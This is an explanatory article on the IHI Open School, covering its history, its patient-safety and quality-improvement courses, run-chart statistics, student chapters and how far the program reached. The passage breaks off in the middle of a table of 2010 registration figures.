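# The IHI Open School: patient-safety education outside the medical curriculum

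## What is the IHI Open School, and why was it set up outside the degree?

The IHI Open School is a program of online courses and local student groups that teaches patient safety and quality improvement to people training for the health professions. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US nonprofit, launched it on 15 September 2008 for students whose degrees taught little of either subject. IHI gave students free accounts until 1 May 2025. Since then, students have needed a paid subscription, either their own or their school's.

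For more than sixteen years, an outside organization provided free teaching in patient safety, a subject most universities had left out. It is still unclear whether this pushed schools to teach the subject themselves or relieved them of the need to.

### The two subjects

Patient safety is the prevention of harm caused by health care itself, and the study of its causes. One of the first cases that the Open School gave its students involved a Code Blue team, the hospital staff who run to a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped, that got lost on the way. The case came from an online journal that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, started in 2003. Readers anonymously report medical errors to the journal, and experts analyze them. AHRQ's *Patient Safety, 2010* (2010) lists the lost team among nine cases that IHI picked, along with medication errors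 and non-sterile procedures. Patient safety specialists would rather examine the signs, the floor plan and the wording of the call than reprimand the staff, because a later team with different members could get lost for the same reasons.

Quality improvement (QI) is the use of measurement and small, tested changes to make a process of care work better. A standard hospital example is reducing early elective deliveries, which are births that doctors bring on before full term with no medical reason. In its timeline of milestones, IHI (2023) reports that its work with Louisiana's hospital association and a state birth-outcomes team cut the statewide rate of these deliveries from an average of 15% to under 2% in two years. IHI offers no comparison with other states, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to IHI.

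The trade article *IHI program building foundation for more quality-conscious providers* describes how Saranya Kurapati, a medical student at Loyola University in Chicago, took the Open School's courses and then examined care at a student-run free clinic. She pulled the charts for three random weeks, which covered about 60 patients, 20 of them diabetic. None of the diabetic patients had had a foot exam in the past year, though diabetes can damage the feet badly enough to end in amputation. She wrote a short note reminding staff to do the exam and record it. On a later Saturday, three of the ten patients were diabetic, and two of those three got proper exams. Three patients are too few to prove much, and Kurapati herself wanted a more robust intervention. But measuring, changing one thing and measuring again is what IHI teaches as the Plan-Do-Study-Act (PDSA) cycle.

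Patient safety and quality improvement reached clinical training late. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year died from errors in their care. According to *Formulation, implementation and evaluation of a distance course for accreditation*, that would make such errors the country's eighth leading cause of death. In 2001 a second report, *Crossing the Quality Chasm*, set out aims for improving care. If much of the harm came from how hospitals organized their work, staff needed to know how to study and change that work, but almost nobody had taught them how.

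### IHI before the Open School

IHI, which was not itself a school, grew out of a group of clinicians, managers and policy people who met in the late 1980s to ask whether manufacturers' quality-control methods would work in health care. The group included two physicians, Donald Berwick and Paul Batalden. IHI's *Our Founders* compares the early meetings to study groups: members read together, shared their data and tried small changes in their own institutions. With money from the John A. Hartford Foundation and other donors, the group became an organization in 1991, and Berwick ran it for nearly two decades.

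IHI's main audience was hospitals. The 100,000 Lives Campaign of 2004, which made it widely known, enlisted more than 3,000 hospitals in the United States. IHI still builds its work on the Model for Improvement, which a closely allied group, Associates in Process Improvement, introduced in 1993. A team using the model answers three questions (what is the aim, how will we measure it, and what change might get us there) and then runs plan-do-study-act (PDSA) cycles.

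IHI had also tried twice to reach students through their schools. In 1994 it started the Interdisciplinary Professional Education Collaborative to make quality improvement a standard part of education in every health profession. In 2003 it started a similar program, the Health Professions Education Collaborative. By IHI's own account, that aim was still far off when the Open School opened. The following year, IHI told students in a promotional text, *IHI Open School for Health Professions* (2009), that most schools "barely touch on these topics" and that IHI was there to fill the void.

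### Why IHI went straight to students

Jill Duncan, the nurse who directed the program, said in its second year that many academic institutions were teaching improvement and safety in a very limited way, and some not at all, "so we wanted to bring it directly to students." A few months after the launch, Pracilio (2009) had written in *1st Annual IHI Open School Chapter Congress* that schools did not typically offer quality and safety even as electives. Pracilio, who worked on quality improvement at Thomas Jefferson University, added that IHI's gains in hospitals would last only if the next generation of leaders came prepared.

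Everyone quoted so far had a program to promote. *Medical students taking free online courses in quality, safety* (O'Reilly, 2009), an article in a physicians' newspaper, reports interviews with educators who mostly agreed about the gap, though they too came from campuses with Open School groups. David Mayer, associate dean for curriculum at the University of Illinois College of Medicine at Chicago, said medical schools had historically not taught subjects such as error reduction, but that this was changing. Caitlin Schaninger, a third-year student at the University of Chicago, said her school did teach topics in quality and safety, but the Open School taught her to form a hypothesis about a problem in care and test it. So the gap was real but varied between schools, and some lacked teaching in method more than in subject matter.

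Duncan also told O'Reilly that many universities were starting to do this work in their curricula, "but change is slow in academic medicine." That is a different justification from the void. If schools were never going to teach the subject, students would need the Open School indefinitely as a replacement, but if schools were only slow, it was a temporary measure that students would ideally stop needing. IHI never really chose between the two. Duncan described the courses both as something students could take for themselves and as material that faculty could build into their teaching in any way they could.

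IHI also kept working with the schools themselves. With money from the Macy Foundation, it joined six schools of medicine and nursing to teach patient safety to students of both professions together. The Macy Foundation's *Retooling for Quality and Safety* reports 1,374 student encounters in one academic year, in classrooms, simulation centers and clinics. IHI also featured *Unmet Needs*, a report by the Lucian Leape Institute, a patient-safety think tank, on how medical schools taught safety. On its podcast page, IHI suggested that the report might be the most important call for reform of medical education since the Flexner Report, the 1910 survey that led to the remaking of American medical schools.

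The IHI Open School opened with a handful of online courses, and its team, looking back after two years, compared it to a startup. They had been fairly sure that students would be interested, but not that busy students would take on another commitment or that faculty would accept the idea. Local groups called chapters, usually led by students, formed on campuses almost at once, and the first chapter meeting took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in January 2009. IHI later added a third part, project-based learning, in which it coaches learners through a real improvement project where they study or work. By 2017, the catalog had passed 30 courses (Madigosky, Deitz and Fink, *IHI Open School Faculty Guide*).

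IHI meant the Open School for students of every health profession. The University of Tennessee Health Science Center's page *IHI Open School* lists medicine, nursing, public health, pharmacy, health administration, dentistry and the allied health professions, with no charge for students in any of them. The mix was deliberate, since several professions work together in hospital care but their students mostly train apart.

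### How a subject becomes required

The Open School began as an extracurricular program, which is organized teaching that students take by choice, outside the degree and for no credit. A student could finish every course without anyone at their own school knowing. The formal curriculum is the teaching that a degree or residency program sets, schedules and assesses. It includes electives, which students choose from a list but which still carry credit.

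The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits US MD programs, requires each school to have a faculty committee in charge of designing and managing the curriculum. The committee must also ensure that the school sets policies on how many hours students spend in required activities. This helps explain Duncan's complaint about slowness, because a new required subject usually needs time already given to another subject, whose teachers are colleagues of the people deciding.

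The LCME can require schools to teach a subject by writing it into its standards, but so far it has not done so for patient safety or quality improvement. LCME's *Functions and Structure* (2025), the edition for the 2026–27 academic year, lists the content that every school must teach, from organ systems and end-of-life care to medical ethics and communication, and neither subject is on the list. The words "patient safety" appear in the heading of a different standard, but the rule there concerns the supervision of students who are seeing patients.

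A recent revision of the LCME's content standard nearly added quality improvement explicitly. The version put out for public comment in October 2025 (LCME, 2025) would have had schools promote students' ability to bring continuous quality improvement into their approach to patient care, and the LCME's notes marked this as a topic that the existing standard did not explicitly include. The adopted text, LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), which takes effect on 1 July 2027, omits the clause. It requires schools to teach how health care delivery systems are structured and function, which leaves room for the subject, and its element titled "Practice-Based Learning and Improvement" deals with the student's own learning. It does name nutrition and the appropriate use of artificial intelligence. A draft for the following year, LCME's *Functions and Structure* (2026), keeps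 the same wording.

That revision is a fair example of the pace, taking nearly two and a half years from start to finish. The LCME approved the structure in principle in February 2025, took comments from October to January, published the final text in March 2026 and gave schools until July 2027. Schools can make changes sooner on their own authority, and many have.

The pressure is more direct in residency, the hospital training in a specialty that follows the medical degree. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), a private nonprofit, accredits residency programs. It sets common requirements for all of them and further ones for each specialty, as Noronha and Pasanen explain. LSU GME's *VI. The Learning and Working Environment*, a copy of the common requirements in an earlier numbering, says residents must have the opportunity to take part in quality improvement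 activities with other professions. This rule is labeled "Core", which ACGME (2026) defines as an element essential to every program. Residents must also receive data on the quality of care for their own patients. A program could provide the required opportunity without teaching a course, but its director has to be able to show some evidence of compliance, and a free set of online courses was easy evidence to offer. IHI's *Content Alignment* now matches its courses to the six competencies that the ACGME expects of residents. Nursing, pharmacy and the other professions have their own accreditors.

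### Pressure on schools, or relief for them

The Open School could have affected schools in opposite ways, and signs of both appeared in its first two years. One was the start of integration, in which quality and safety are taught inside the formal curriculum with their own time, teachers and assessment. Chapters lobbied for more quality and safety in their schools' curricula. After her work on foot exams, Kurapati created a QI elective for Loyola's fourth-year students with a hospital physician who agreed to teach it, and she hoped the school would adopt it into the curriculum.

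IHI uses the word "integration" more loosely. Madigosky and colleagues count any deliberate use of an Open School course within a wider educational experience as "curriculum integration", even a single lesson assigned as homework. Their guide also describes programs that tell trainees to complete the courses in their own time and hand in the certificates, and recommends this to schools that cannot yet put much time or money into the subject. Such a school is outsourcing, because it requires the subject but leaves the teaching to someone else. A school might go further and teach less than it otherwise would have because the courses exist. This substitution is much harder to detect, because it requires knowing what the school would have done without the courses.

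Vineet Arora, an assistant dean at the University of Chicago's medical school and faculty adviser to its Open School chapter, told O'Reilly in 2009 that the program "takes the edge off of us a little bit." She also said that it inspired the faculty to think about their next steps.

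## What do the courses teach, and how does a student earn the certificate?

Each course is a series of short online lessons with video and interactive discussion, which students usually take alone. Madigosky and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a lesson took 15 to 45 minutes, and IHI's current estimates fit that range. The course on the Model for Improvement, for example, has five lessons and takes an hour and a half. Much of the teaching uses cases. In the opening safety lesson, people harmed by health care describe how the harm changed their lives.

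Almost every lesson ends with five or six multiple-choice questions. The pass mark was 75% in 2017, but IHI's *How to improve my score on Open School courses*, an undated help page, gives it as 80%. Either mark requires four right answers out of five, or five out of six. Students can retake a test as often as they like, and IHI encourages them to think of the tests as "open-book" quizzes.

To earn the Basic Certificate in Quality and Safety, a student completes 13 introductory courses, which IHI estimates take 17.75 hours in total. The student can print a certificate for each course and another for the full set. The student doesn't have to carry out a project.

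The catalog around those 13 courses grew from a handful at the launch to 39 by 2025. IHI's *Course Catalog* listed 38 in November 2026, including courses on climate change, substance use disorders and conservative prescribing. IHI has also rearranged the basics. An older list, Hamad Medical Corporation's *CME IHI Course Catalog*, puts run charts in QI 106, a course that no longer exists. IHI redesigned the certificate in 2016. It has scheduled updates to all 13 courses between 14 December 2026 and 8 January 2027 (IHI, 2026). Two people with the same certificate may therefore have studied somewhat different material.

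### The thirteen courses

Five of the courses teach quality improvement (QI) and five teach patient safety (PS). The other three introduce population health (TA, for "Triple Aim"), person- and family-centered care (PFC) and leadership (L).

| Course | What it teaches |
|---|---|
| QI 101: Introduction to Healthcare Improvement | The problems that health systems share, and the aims in *Crossing the Quality Chasm* |
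| QI 102: How to Improve with the Model for Improvement | Setting an aim, choosing measures, and finding changes to test |
| QI 103: Testing and Measuring Changes with PDSA Cycles | Collecting data during a test and using it to plan the next one |
| QI 104: Interpreting Data | Run charts and other graphs for telling real change from chance |
| QI 105: Leading Quality Improvement | Managing a project to completion with people from several professions |
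| PS 101: Introduction to Patient Safety | Why care harms people, and how staff can raise small concerns early |
| PS 102: From Error to Harm | The kinds of unsafe act, and how an error reaches a patient |
| PS 103: Human Factors and Safety | Designing equipment and routines around the limits of human attention and memory |
| PS 104: Teamwork and Communication | Structured ways to pass on information, especially when a patient changes hands |
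| PS 105: Responding to Adverse Events | What to say and do after harm, for the patient and for the caregiver involved |
| TA 101: Introduction to the Triple Aim for Populations | Extending improvement in clinical care to entire populations |
| PFC 101: Introduction to Person- and Family-Centered Care | The relationship between patient and provider that best promotes health |
| L 101: Introduction to Healthcare Leadership | What successful leaders do, and techniques they use to improve care |

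### Why safety teaching starts with systems

An earlier version of the introductory safety course, preserved in IHI's summary sheet *Patient Safety 100*, taught that most harm comes from "bad systems and not bad people". The sheet gives no figure for "most". The argument is based on psychologist James Reason's classification of unsafe acts, which IHI still teaches.

Reason distinguished four kinds of unsafe act. In a slip, a nurse means to press one button and presses another. In a lapse, a nurse forgets to give a drug. In a mistake, the action goes as intended but was the wrong one to take. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. Nobody chooses to slip or forget, so a reprimand does little to stop the next person from doing the same. A violation is a choice, and the courses leave room for accountability, which IHI includes among the parts of a safety culture. But it is still worth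 asking whether the rule was workable, since colleagues may all be skipping the same step.

The courses use the Swiss cheese model to explain how an error leads to harm. Each defense is a slice with holes in it, and a patient is harmed when the holes line up. Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each check a prescription, and each misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If a staff shortage makes each of them miss one in five, one error in 125 gets through, eight times as many, even though nobody has become careless. IHI calls a background weakness like this shortage a latent error, as opposed to the active failure of the person who gives the wrong dose. An investigation that looks only at the nurse's mistake leaves the shortage uncorrected.

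Human factors, the subject of PS 103, is the study of how people interact with their tools and surroundings. The course covers several ways to design for people who will sometimes slip or forget. A hospital can simplify a procedure by removing steps, or standardize it so that every ward does it the same way. It can add redundancy, such as a second nurse who checks the dose. It can constrain what people can do, for example by keeping a dangerous concentrate off the ward. A forcing function is the strictest method, because it blocks the next step until the person has taken the required action. For example, a pump might not start until someone enters the patient's weight. The last lesson covers the new errors that technology can introduce.

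Root cause analysis applies the same thinking to one event. Patient Safety Learning's *Redesigning event review with root cause analyses and actions* describes a version that IHI teaches. Soon after the incident, a small team interviews those involved, draws a flowchart of what happened and looks for weaknesses such as poor equipment design, inadequate training or too few resources. For the Code Blue team that got lost, the flowchart would run from the emergency call to the bedside and mark each point where the team lost time. The hospital would then fix the signs or reword the call. The method's name includes "actions" because the analysis protects patients only if it leads to changes.

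The certificate does not include PS 201, IHI's main course on root cause analysis, a method for investigating accidents. The subscription IHI now sells to universities covers the 13 certificate courses and, since June 2026, a course on adapting care to a patient's circumstances. A student can therefore finish every course the university has paid for without taking PS 201.

### An improvement project with numbers

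A hypothetical clinic can show how the Model for Improvement works. Its nurses try to phone patients within 48 hours of discharge from the hospital, to catch problems with medicines and missed appointments. They manage this for about 40% of patients.

The model's first question is what the team is trying to accomplish. The clinic writes that by 30 June, three months from now, it will reach 80% of patients by phone within 48 hours of discharge. The aim includes a number and a date because "call more patients" would be too vague to test.

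The next question is how the team will know that a change is an improvement. IHI's *QI 102* recommends three types of measure. A process measure tracks whether staff are doing what they planned, here the weekly share of patients reached in time. The clinic has to define "reached in time" precisely. A voicemail doesn't count, and the 48 hours start at the discharge time on the hospital's record. An outcome measure tracks what happens to patients, such as the share who are back in the hospital within 30 days. A balancing measure tracks whether the change causes problems elsewhere, such as longer hold times for other callers when nurses spend the morning calling discharged patients.

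The clinic's aim is about a process, and the clinic could reach 80% without making any patient better off, so it also needs the outcome measure.

The last question is what change to try. The nurses suspect they call late because the hospital's paperwork arrives late, so they test a remedy on a very small scale, with one PDSA cycle in week 11 and another in week 12.

In the first cycle, the plan is for one nurse to phone the ward each morning for the names of discharged patients. She predicts that she will reach four of the next five in time. She does it and reaches three. She studies the result and sees that the ward's list was complete but two of the phone numbers were out of date. She acts on this by keeping the morning call and looking for a way to fix the numbers.

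The plan for the second cycle is for the ward clerk to check each patient's phone number before the patient leaves. The nurse again predicts that she will reach four out of five patients, and this time she does. All the numbers worked, but the fifth patient didn't answer. Each call took about ten minutes. The clinic decides that all its nurses will adopt the routine from week 13 and that it will monitor hold times.

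Ten patients are far too few to estimate a percentage, but they were enough to expose the bad phone numbers before the whole clinic had changed its routine. QI 103 teaches learners to make later tests larger or broader as their confidence grows. To find out whether the full routine works, the clinic needs a run chart, which is a line graph of a measure over time with the median drawn across it. It would plot these figures:

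| Weeks | Patients reached within 48 hours, week by week (%) | Compared with the baseline median of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10, before any change | 38, 35, 44, 41, 39, 46, 42, 33, 39, 43 | Five above, five below |
| 11–12, small tests | 42, 39 | One above, one below |
| 13–18, whole clinic | 52, 58, 55, 67, 72, 76 | All six above |

The clinic calculates the median from the first ten weeks and then freezes it so that later results can't raise it. IHI's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017) also calls for ten data points before calculating a median. A team with no old records needn't wait that long to begin. Lloyd (2018), who teaches measurement for IHI, supports plotting from the first point and would allow a median after four or five.

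Plotting data every week can reveal patterns that before-and-after averages miss. *The run chart*, a 2011 article by Perla, Provost and Murray, gives an example of three units that each cut their average time for a task from 70 minutes to 30 after a change. A standard significance test gave a very strong result for all three. Plotting the times showed a lasting improvement in one unit, but in another, times had already been falling before the change, and in the third, the gain didn't last.

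### Telling a real shift from chance

IHI's *QI 104* teaches four rules for spotting patterns that chance is unlikely to produce. They are presumably the four in Perla and colleagues' article, since two of its co-authors, Provost and Murray, also wrote for the Open School's improvement courses. Under the shift rule, six or more points in a row on the same side of the median signal a real change. Points on the median neither extend nor break the run. The clinic meets the rule in week 18.

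The probability behind the rule is that of tossing a coin. Suppose the new routine made no difference. Half the baseline weeks lie above the median, so each later week has roughly a one-in-two chance of landing above it too. If the weeks are independent, the chance that all six do so is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

The rule also applies to six in a row below the median, which doubles the chance to 1/32, or about 3.1%. Six is the shortest run that qualifies, because the chance of five in a row on either side is 6.25%, above the 5% threshold that Perla and colleagues use.

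The real risk of a false alarm is higher, because the clinic's median comes from only ten weeks and may be too low by chance. Allowing for that raises the probability of six straight weeks above the median from 1.6% to somewhere between 3% and 6%. A run can also start at many points on a long chart. In 18 tosses of a fair coin, a run of six or more heads or six or more tails occurs about 21% of the time, and in 24 tosses about 29%. The clinic is much less likely to be misled this way than a team that searches an old chart for any run of six, because the clinic knew in advance that any change should begin in week 13.

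*Diagnostic Value of Run Chart Analysis* (Anhøj, 2015) tested Perla and colleagues' rules on simulated data. The rules gave a false signal in 466 of 1,000 24-point charts where nothing had changed, and detected 990 of 1,000 large real shifts. Anhøj's own pair of rules gave 73 false signals and detected 885 shifts. Anhøj was comparing his own method with its rivals, but he published the code, and 466 false signals is far too many for rules meant to screen out chance. Some of the excess comes from the trend rule, which looks for five points in a row all rising or all falling. *Run Charts Revisited* (Anhøj and Olesen, 2014) had already found this rule "virtually useless" for detecting gradual change.

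Under Anhøj's rules, the required run gets longer as the chart gains points. The longest run expected by chance is about log₂(n) + 3, rounded to the nearest whole number, where n is the number of points not on the median. For the clinic's 18 points that gives seven, so the clinic would need eight in a row, which it could have by week 20. Little ran his own simulations in *Update on Run Chart Rules* and judged six a reasonable rule of thumb for charts of fewer than 20 points. Teaching has moved some way towards the stricter view. The handout *Run Chart Rules*, which draws on the 2022 edition of Provost and Murray's textbook, sets the threshold at eight in a row once a chart has more than 20 points. Slides from the Academic Pediatric Association (2026) give the rule as "Six (or 8)". For a project like the clinic's, waiting two more weeks would do little harm.

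Even a genuine shift doesn't establish its cause. The hospital might have started sending its paperwork faster in week 13, for example. This is why IHI tells teams to mark outside events on the chart as well as their own tests. The clinic is also still at 76%, short of its 80% aim.

### The Practicum, and what the certificate can show

Students who wanted to run a real project like this could take the Quality Improvement Practicum, part of the coached project work that IHI added to the courses. In 2017 its learner's guide was QI 301, the only course at that level, and faculty advisors had a separate guide. The Practicum was not part of the certificate, and IHI's November 2026 catalog no longer lists the learner's guide.

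The University of Stirling in Scotland built both the certificate and the Practicum into its nursing curriculum, and Madigosky and colleagues report that more than 600 students completed projects as a result. Brian James, who taught there, said that early setbacks deterred some students, though many were very positive by the end. This account comes from a guide that promotes the courses, so a positive outcome can be expected. The setbacks are more informative because they involve practical problems that students don't meet in an online lesson, such as a ward clerk forgetting to check phone numbers.

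A multiple-choice test can show whether a student can tell a process measure from a balancing measure or find a run of six on a chart, but not whether the student could write a workable aim from scratch, persuade staff on a busy ward to cooperate, or notice that colleagues are counting voicemails as calls. Open books and unlimited retakes make sense for teaching, but they weaken the certificate as evidence of understanding, because a student who doesn't understand the material may still pass on a third try at questions they have already seen.

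IHI describes the certificate as a "micro-credential" that lets employers know the holder has "proficiency" in the subject. That claim is too strong. Madigosky and colleagues' guide cites a five-step scale of skill in quality improvement on which "proficient" is the fourth step, after novice, advanced beginner and competent, and before expert. The same guide calls the 13 courses introductory and says there is "no replacement" for leading a real project. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant can improve care would learn more from a run chart from a project the applicant has led.

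## What do the student chapters do?

Students who wanted to lead a project could look for one through their campus chapter. A faculty member usually advises the chapter's student leaders. The University of Chicago's chapter, led by Caitlin Schaninger, had 25 members in May 2009, O'Reilly reported. The University of Washington's chapter began in 2010 and soon had more than 70 members, including faculty advisers, from all of the university's health sciences schools, according to *UW's Institute for Healthcare Improvement Open School examines quality and safety issues* (University of Washington, 2011).

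Recruiting took work, especially outside universities. The organizer of one hospital-based chapter wrote on the program's blog, IHI Open School (2009), that posters went unnoticed among the lunch menus and resident schedules on the walls, and that email alone did not work. Meeting people in person worked better, even for 15 minutes, if the organizer told them what the student and the hospital would gain.

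The simplest event for a chapter to hold is a talk. Duke University's chapter has run a monthly series, with speakers who included hospital executives, a patient safety officer and a malpractice lawyer. Students join for free by subscribing to mailing lists, and Duke IHI Open School's *Mission & History* puts membership at over 600 in 2019. Attendance was much lower, at 40 to 70 people per event, according to a December 2018 handout (Duke IHI Open School, 2018). Between 50% and 60% of attendees came from medicine, 20–30% from business and only 5–10% from nursing. A chapter's membership figure may therefore mostly reflect the size of its mailing list, and a chapter open to every profession can still be made up mostly of medical students.

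Some activities require more work from students. Emory IHI Open School runs an annual competition in which teams of three to five students propose solutions to a problem in health care delivery, for a share of $9,000 in prizes. It also pairs health professions students with engineering undergraduates at Georgia Tech, who spend a semester designing a medical device.

### Projects at Duke and a clinic in Cincinnati

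Medical and nursing students founded Duke's chapter in January 2009. IHI later chose it as a pilot site for the Practicum, and that work grew into the Quality & Innovation Scholars Program (QISP). According to Duke IHI Open School's *About QISP*, students apply for a six-month placement with Duke health system faculty who are already doing improvement work. They also complete Open School courses and attend faculty-led discussions. The chapter's *Past QISP Projects* includes projects on hand hygiene in the children's emergency department and on prescribing naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

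Students who join existing work don't have to find a problem and a willing ward, and the faculty member is still there when they leave. However, they get less practice in choosing an aim and persuading others to pursue it. Places were also limited, with 38 scholars in the program in 2018, when the chapter had more than 500 members.

Duke IHI Open School's *Who We Are* also mentions invitations for students to join real root cause analyses of major events, such as an operation on the wrong part of a patient's body. Students who took only the online certificate courses will have had much less exposure to root cause analysis.

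The University of Cincinnati's chapter, which started in May 2010, set up a free clinic above a charity's food pantry to give students a place to practice. Students of medicine, nursing, pharmacy and the allied health professions run the clinic, and faculty volunteers supervise them. In pairs, the students measure patients' blood pressure and blood sugar and ask about their health goals. They don't diagnose or treat patients, but they have sent some to the emergency department, and they help the patients who have no primary care doctor, about a third, find one.

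Each week the students pick a part of the clinic to test and improve. University of Cincinnati's *Clinic Brings Disciplines and Students Together for Patient Care* (2012) describes a Saturday in August when they tried out new interview forms. They wanted to know whether patients and caregivers could understand and answer every question, and whether a new volunteer could use the forms easily. This is close to a PDSA cycle, and because the clinic was their own, the students could run it without asking a busy ward to change anything. The article gives no before-and-after figures, so it is better evidence that students practiced the method than that the clinic improved.

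Other chapters worked directly in hospitals. When IHI's community manager visited Georgetown University in November 2011, many of the chapter's 70 students were working on eight projects at the university hospital, according to IHI Open School's *Tackling Quality Improvement Projects At Georgetown University* (2011). A hospital resident had founded the chapter, and two health administration students led it.

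Chapters also gave students a way to seek changes in what their schools taught. In March 2009 Vanderbilt's chapter was planning an elective that would give medical students credit for improvement work across the medical center. Its members thought they could offer it by the next semester, helped by having a senior associate dean as an adviser (IHI Open School, 2009). Students who took only the online courses had no comparable access to a dean. The chapter was less sure of support for an elective open to students from other schools. At Duke, students designed a two-week course in quality, management and leadership for the medical school, and the chapter at the University of British Columbia campaigned for course credit.

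### The workshops at Baylor

The chapter at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston taught its own workshops and measured the results. *Efficacy of quality improvement and patient safety workshops for students* (Shah, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) describes 13 voluntary sessions held between 2015 and 2018, at lunchtime or in the evening, for medical and physician assistant students. Each session covered one of five topics, with a short talk followed by practice. For process mapping, which means drawing the steps of a routine to find where it goes wrong, students interviewed staff in a county hospital's emergency department. They tried PDSA cycles on everyday activities as well as medical cases.

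Attendees filled in surveys before and after each session. They rated their confidence in using the skill on a five-point scale and answered one to three knowledge questions. The chapter got complete data from 185 of 209 attendees. The attendance figures for the five topics add up to 209, so a student who came to two workshops presumably counts twice.

| Workshop | Complete surveys | Average rise in confidence (points) | Correct answers, before and after |
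|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause analysis | 31 | 1.65 | 26% → 96% |
| Patient handoffs | 62 | 2.24 | 80% → 91% |
| Process mapping | 41 | 2.07 | 43% → 96% |
| PDSA cycles | 31 | 2.16 | 48% → 85% |
| Evidence-based medicine | 20 | 0.90 | 18% → 88% |

Across all the workshops, students' confidence rose by 1.95 points. Among the 139 who answered the question, comfort with teaching the skill to a colleague rose by 1.96 points. Knowledge improved significantly in every topic except handoffs (the transfer of a patient from one caregiver or team to the next), where students already knew most of the answers.

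A two-point gain in confidence is a poor guide to how much someone has learned. Handoffs had the largest rise in confidence and the smallest rise in correct answers. Evidence-based medicine had the smallest rise in confidence, but correct answers rose by 70 percentage points, as much as in any topic. Shah and colleagues suggest that evidence-based medicine and root cause analysis are more complex and that students have less chance to use them early in training.

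The knowledge scores also have problems. Students took the same survey twice, an hour or two apart, the second time just after a session on the topic. A rise from 26% to 96% shows that they could pick up the answer, but not that they would remember it on a ward the following year. The student leaders had written the questions for the chapter's internal use, and nobody had independently validated them. The same leaders designed the workshops, taught most of them and ran the study.

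The study had no control group. This matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because little apart from the workshop could have raised the scores over a single lunch hour. But the study can't show whether the hands-on format worked better than an hour with one of IHI's online courses would have.

The study also used one-tailed tests, which can detect only improvement, on the grounds that teaching wouldn't be expected to lower scores. When scores rise, this halves the p-value and makes the result more likely to count as significant. All four knowledge gains would still be significant if the reported p-values were doubled, so the choice of test made little difference here.

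Students chose to attend the lunchtime workshops, on topics such as root cause analysis, so they were probably keener than their classmates. Their stated likelihood of pursuing improvement projects in their careers rose by only 0.45 points, perhaps because many were already interested. Baylor required a patient safety course in the second year, but only about a fifth of attendees had been formally taught the topic of their workshop.

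Student leaders spent roughly 8–12 hours preparing and delivering a new workshop, and faculty spent two to four hours. Repeat workshops took much less time. A school with few teachers trained in the subject could run them if it had students willing to do most of the work.

### How many chapters are left?

The network grew quickly at first. By May 2009, less than eight months after the launch, 122 schools in 12 countries had chapters. In September 2010, IHI Open School reported that people had started more than 250 chapters in 35 countries. In February 2017, Madigosky and colleagues reported more than 830 chapters, including groups at health care organizations.

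A count of chapters started can only rise, because a chapter that closes stays in the total. The 2017 guide describes its 830 as groups that "meet face-to-face", which implies that they were active, but it doesn't explain how IHI checked. The number of active chapters could be much lower than the number started. The total grew by about 580 between those last two counts, or 90 a year. If the 830 included every chapter ever started, and each lasted five years, only about 450 would still have been meeting.

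There seems to be no public count of chapters for 2026. In October 2021, an IHI announcement on Business Wire still described people as enrolled "online and in local chapters". IHI's updates since August 2024 cover courses, subscriptions and a new online community for faculty, but not the chapters. IHI now sells mainly to institutions, so it has an obvious reason to put faculty first, but it hasn't announced an end to the chapter network.

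Some chapters appear more active than others. Emory's is clearly active and has advertised its 2026 competition to students across the United States. Its website still offers "free online courses", but since May 2025 these can be free to students only if someone else pays. In September 2026 the Minnesota chapter's page, IHI UMN's *The Institute for Healthcare Improvement Open School University of Minnesota Chapter*, listed five officers, 12 members and no events, and the section on membership benefits contained only the website template's instruction to fill it in. Duke IHI Open School's *Other Resources* shows that the newest post on the chapter's site invites applications for the 2022–23 scholars program. A neglected website is weak evidence that a chapter has closed, since students may have moved to another platform. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the 2017 figure of 830 as the network's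 current size.

### Leaders who graduate

Running a chapter is good practice for students, but depending on students to run it makes the chapter fragile. Medical students spend their later years on hospital rotations, often away from campus, and then graduate. Most students at Baylor's workshops were in their first two years, and the chapter had to ask the heads of the internal medicine rotation to release older students. A leader may have only a year or two to learn the job and find a successor.

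The chapter at the University of North Texas Health Science Center faded during the pandemic lockdowns. The center's *Students revive HSC's IHI Open School Chapter* describes how three students, one in public health and two in osteopathic medicine, brought it back, apparently by early 2023. Each had been looking separately for a group where students of different professions could learn from one another. They had to review the bylaws and update the chapter's mission before restarting. The pandemic disrupted student life everywhere, so graduating leaders alone don't explain the lapse, but a long pause is especially damaging when the people who know how to run a group leave during it.

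The revived chapter had 36 members and a five-person board with no president. UNT Health Science Center reports that board members could take over for one another when one had an exam. That helps within a year, but it won't help much if the whole board graduates together. SaferCare Texas, the university's patient safety department, has been involved from the start. The three students met through it, and it oversees the chapter with staff who remain after students graduate.

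Jacksonville University's *Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Open School Chapter* lists Teri Chenot, who chairs the university's programs in healthcare quality and safety, as both chapter leader and faculty adviser. This should help the chapter last, but it gives students less practice in leading.

Cincinnati's chapter ran a clinic, so patients, a partner charity and supervising faculty would notice if it stopped. An April 2025 copy of University of Cincinnati College of Medicine's *Service-Learning Opportunities* still lists "UC Open School" as a student-run clinic at the same charity. Its volunteers now include dental hygiene and social work students, whom the chapter was just beginning to bring in during 2012. The entry describes health screenings, education and supplies for people on low incomes, but doesn't mention IHI or quality improvement.

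## How many people did it reach, compared with formal curricula?

By 2025, IHI was advertising more than 9 million completed Open School courses. Probably between 700,000 and 2.3 million people completed them, and IHI has not published how many were students. Schools' own teaching also spread during these years. Almost half of North American medical schools had a patient safety curriculum by 2012, but formal teaching often lasted only a few hours.

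### Registering, finishing and earning the certificate

IHI has published figures for people registered, people who have completed a course, certificate holders, and courses completed, which are easy to confuse. A nursing student who opens an account counts as registered even if she never starts a lesson. If she finishes the course on human factors, she also counts as a person who has completed a course. If she then earns the Basic Certificate, she counts as one certificate holder but accounts for 13 completed courses.

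In May 2009, O'Reilly reported that 12,000 students had registered and that about 4,000 medical students were taking classes. IHI Open School published a fuller set of figures on its second anniversary, in September 2010:

| Students and residents, September 2010 | Number | Share of those registered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on IHI's website | more than 38,000 | 100% |
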